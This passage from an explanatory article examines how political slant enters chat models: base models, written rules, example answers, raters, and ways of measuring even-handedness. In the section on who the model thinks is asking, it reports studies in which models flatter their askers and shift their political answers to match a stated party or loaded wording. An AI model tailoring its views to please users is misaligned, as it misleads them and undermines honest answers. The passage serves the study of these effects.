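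These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues. A model may pick up a left-right lean from web pages and a national lean later in training, and base models can differ in how they lean. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and others that some base models leaned right and moved left only after further training.

Bladon and Bent's study measures the combined effect of everything a developer adds between the base model and the chat version, which may include example answers, human ratings, AI ratings and written rules. Despite its title, the study can't isolate the effect of human raters.

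### Written rules and example answers

Some written rules are meant to counteract political slant. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answers that fit a list of written character traits, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One trait is to answer so that readers could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values as well as more progressive ones.

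Such rules make it harder to tell from a model's slant how much its raters' beliefs influenced it. Suppose raters' beliefs shift a model ten points to the left and the rules shift it eight points back. The model will lean only two points to the left, and an outsider could easily conclude that the raters had hardly any influence.

Example answers can also change a model's politics, even when very few of them are about politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had an AI model write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions about economics. The answers were in dry academic prose and named no parties or politicians. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment.

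An AI judge scored every response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On subjects outside the training data, the copy trained on right-leaning economics moved 0.19 to the right on average, and the one trained on left-leaning economics moved 0.17 to the left. Training on just 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who emphasised diversity, moved the model 0.15 to the left.

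The political lean sometimes extended to choices about physical direction. When asked to choose between left and right or between clockwise and anticlockwise, the original model picked right or clockwise 47 percent of the time. The copy with right-leaning economics did so 54 percent of the time, and the left-leaning copy 42 percent. At least part of the change may therefore come from associations between words rather than an organised ideology.

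The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, with shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the effect in GPT-4.1. The left-leaning copy's shift fell by about half, and the right-leaning copy still differed clearly from the original on only two of ten subjects.

If ratings work the same way, a belief effect on a few contested topics could spread to topics that no rater ever saw. But Graham and colleagues trained on finished answers that all leaned in the same direction, rather than on ratings. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used preference data to push two small models towards a chosen ideology, but an AI model had written every pair so that the preferred answer came from the desired side. In the licensing example, the raters' favoured side wins only 59 percent of comparisons. Nobody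 has shown that such a mild imbalance in real ratings spreads to other subjects.

The experiment with workplace answers also suggests that the people or AI models who write a developer's example answers may influence its model's politics as much as the raters do, even when the answers are about performance reviews.

### Testing a model for even-handedness

To work out how much raters contribute to slant, one first has to measure it. Anthropic does this by giving a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, for instance to make the case for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader then checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. With 1,350 pairs of requests, six models available in late 2025 got these scores:

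| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so Anthropic had two other models repeat some of the grading. Sonnet gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs and the same as GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Still, the top four models are within three points of each other, so a different grader might well have ranked them differently.

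Some of the graders' disagreements weren't random, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only a comment that the issue was complex, not what the user had asked for. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was better argued. Claude failed these pairs, which seems closer to the written criteria. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

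The models also ran under different conditions, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that these prompts can noticeably change the results.

A high score doesn't rule out slant either. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favour the left when a user asks for its own view. That may be why models can do well on this test and still seem left-leaning to most Americans.

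### Who the model thinks is asking

Researchers more often measure slant by giving models opinion surveys. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the answers depend on who is asking. They asked six models from five companies questions from a popular political quiz and from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 30,990 responses. In some runs, they added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

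For the 500 Pew questions that most divide the two parties, they compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans:

| Stated asker | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence from a conservative asker moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican one. A progressive's sentence had a much smaller effect, and Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because models already assume that an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models which answer the unidentified asker would like to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive and 19 percent for the conservative. The models nearly always described the unidentified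 asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

If that assumption explained most of the lean, the lean should shrink when the asker clearly isn't an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" and a retiree who had received the survey in the mail. The student made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers to the right, but by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. So adapting to the presumed asker probably explains only a little of the usual lean, unless the models also predict that ordinary Americans want left-leaning answers.

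A model could also interpret the conservative's sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", partly as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly accounts for some of the change.

Averaging the results for the two partisan askers can roughly separate slant from sycophancy. For every model, that average must lie between about 50 and 68 percent, where 50 would mean no lean. The steady part of the lean therefore looks considerably smaller than the lean in the usual results of 70 to 77 percent. This assumes that the two sentences are equally strong signals, which is hard to check.

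Users rarely state their party, but their choice of words can reveal it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same political questions in the vocabulary of each side, such as "illegal immigrants" versus "undocumented migrants". Changing the words reversed the side the model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven openly available models and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. Even slightly loaded wording in a survey could therefore distort its measure of a model's slant.

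This sort of adaptation could come from users rewarding answers that agreed with them, or from pretraining. A pretrained model will have been trained on many conversations between people with similar politics, and may continue a conservative's question with a conservative's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't identify the cause, so even the sycophantic part of a model's politics can't be assumed to come from its raters.

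### How much of the slant comes from raters?

Nobody can yet measure how much of a deployed model's slant comes from raters' beliefs. Raters are unlikely to be the only cause, since OLMo 3 leaned left before anyone had rated it, and the reward models trained on facts also leaned left. But raters' beliefs probably contribute something, because people rate arguments higher when they agree with them, reward models learn from such ratings, and Ali and colleagues found that different groups of raters produce different models. No experiment has yet traced a political belief from the raters to the trained model's positions.

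Comparing a base model with its finished version doesn't even put an upper limit on how much the raters changed it. If a model moves five points to the left during post-training, the raters may have moved it fifteen points left and the written rules ten points back. Or the example answers may have caused the whole shift.

A developer could find out more by training three copies of one base model on the same pairs of answers and with the same written rules. Supporters of gun licensing would rate the answers for the first copy, opponents for the second, and an equal mix of both for the third. The developer would then test each copy with users from both sides, to separate slant from sycophancy towards the user. If the three copies favoured licensing in 80, 60 and 70 percent of their answers, respectively, choosing raters from only one side would have moved the model about ten points from the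 balanced copy. The balanced copy would still be 20 points above an even split, and that gap would probably come mostly from something other than the raters' views on licensing.
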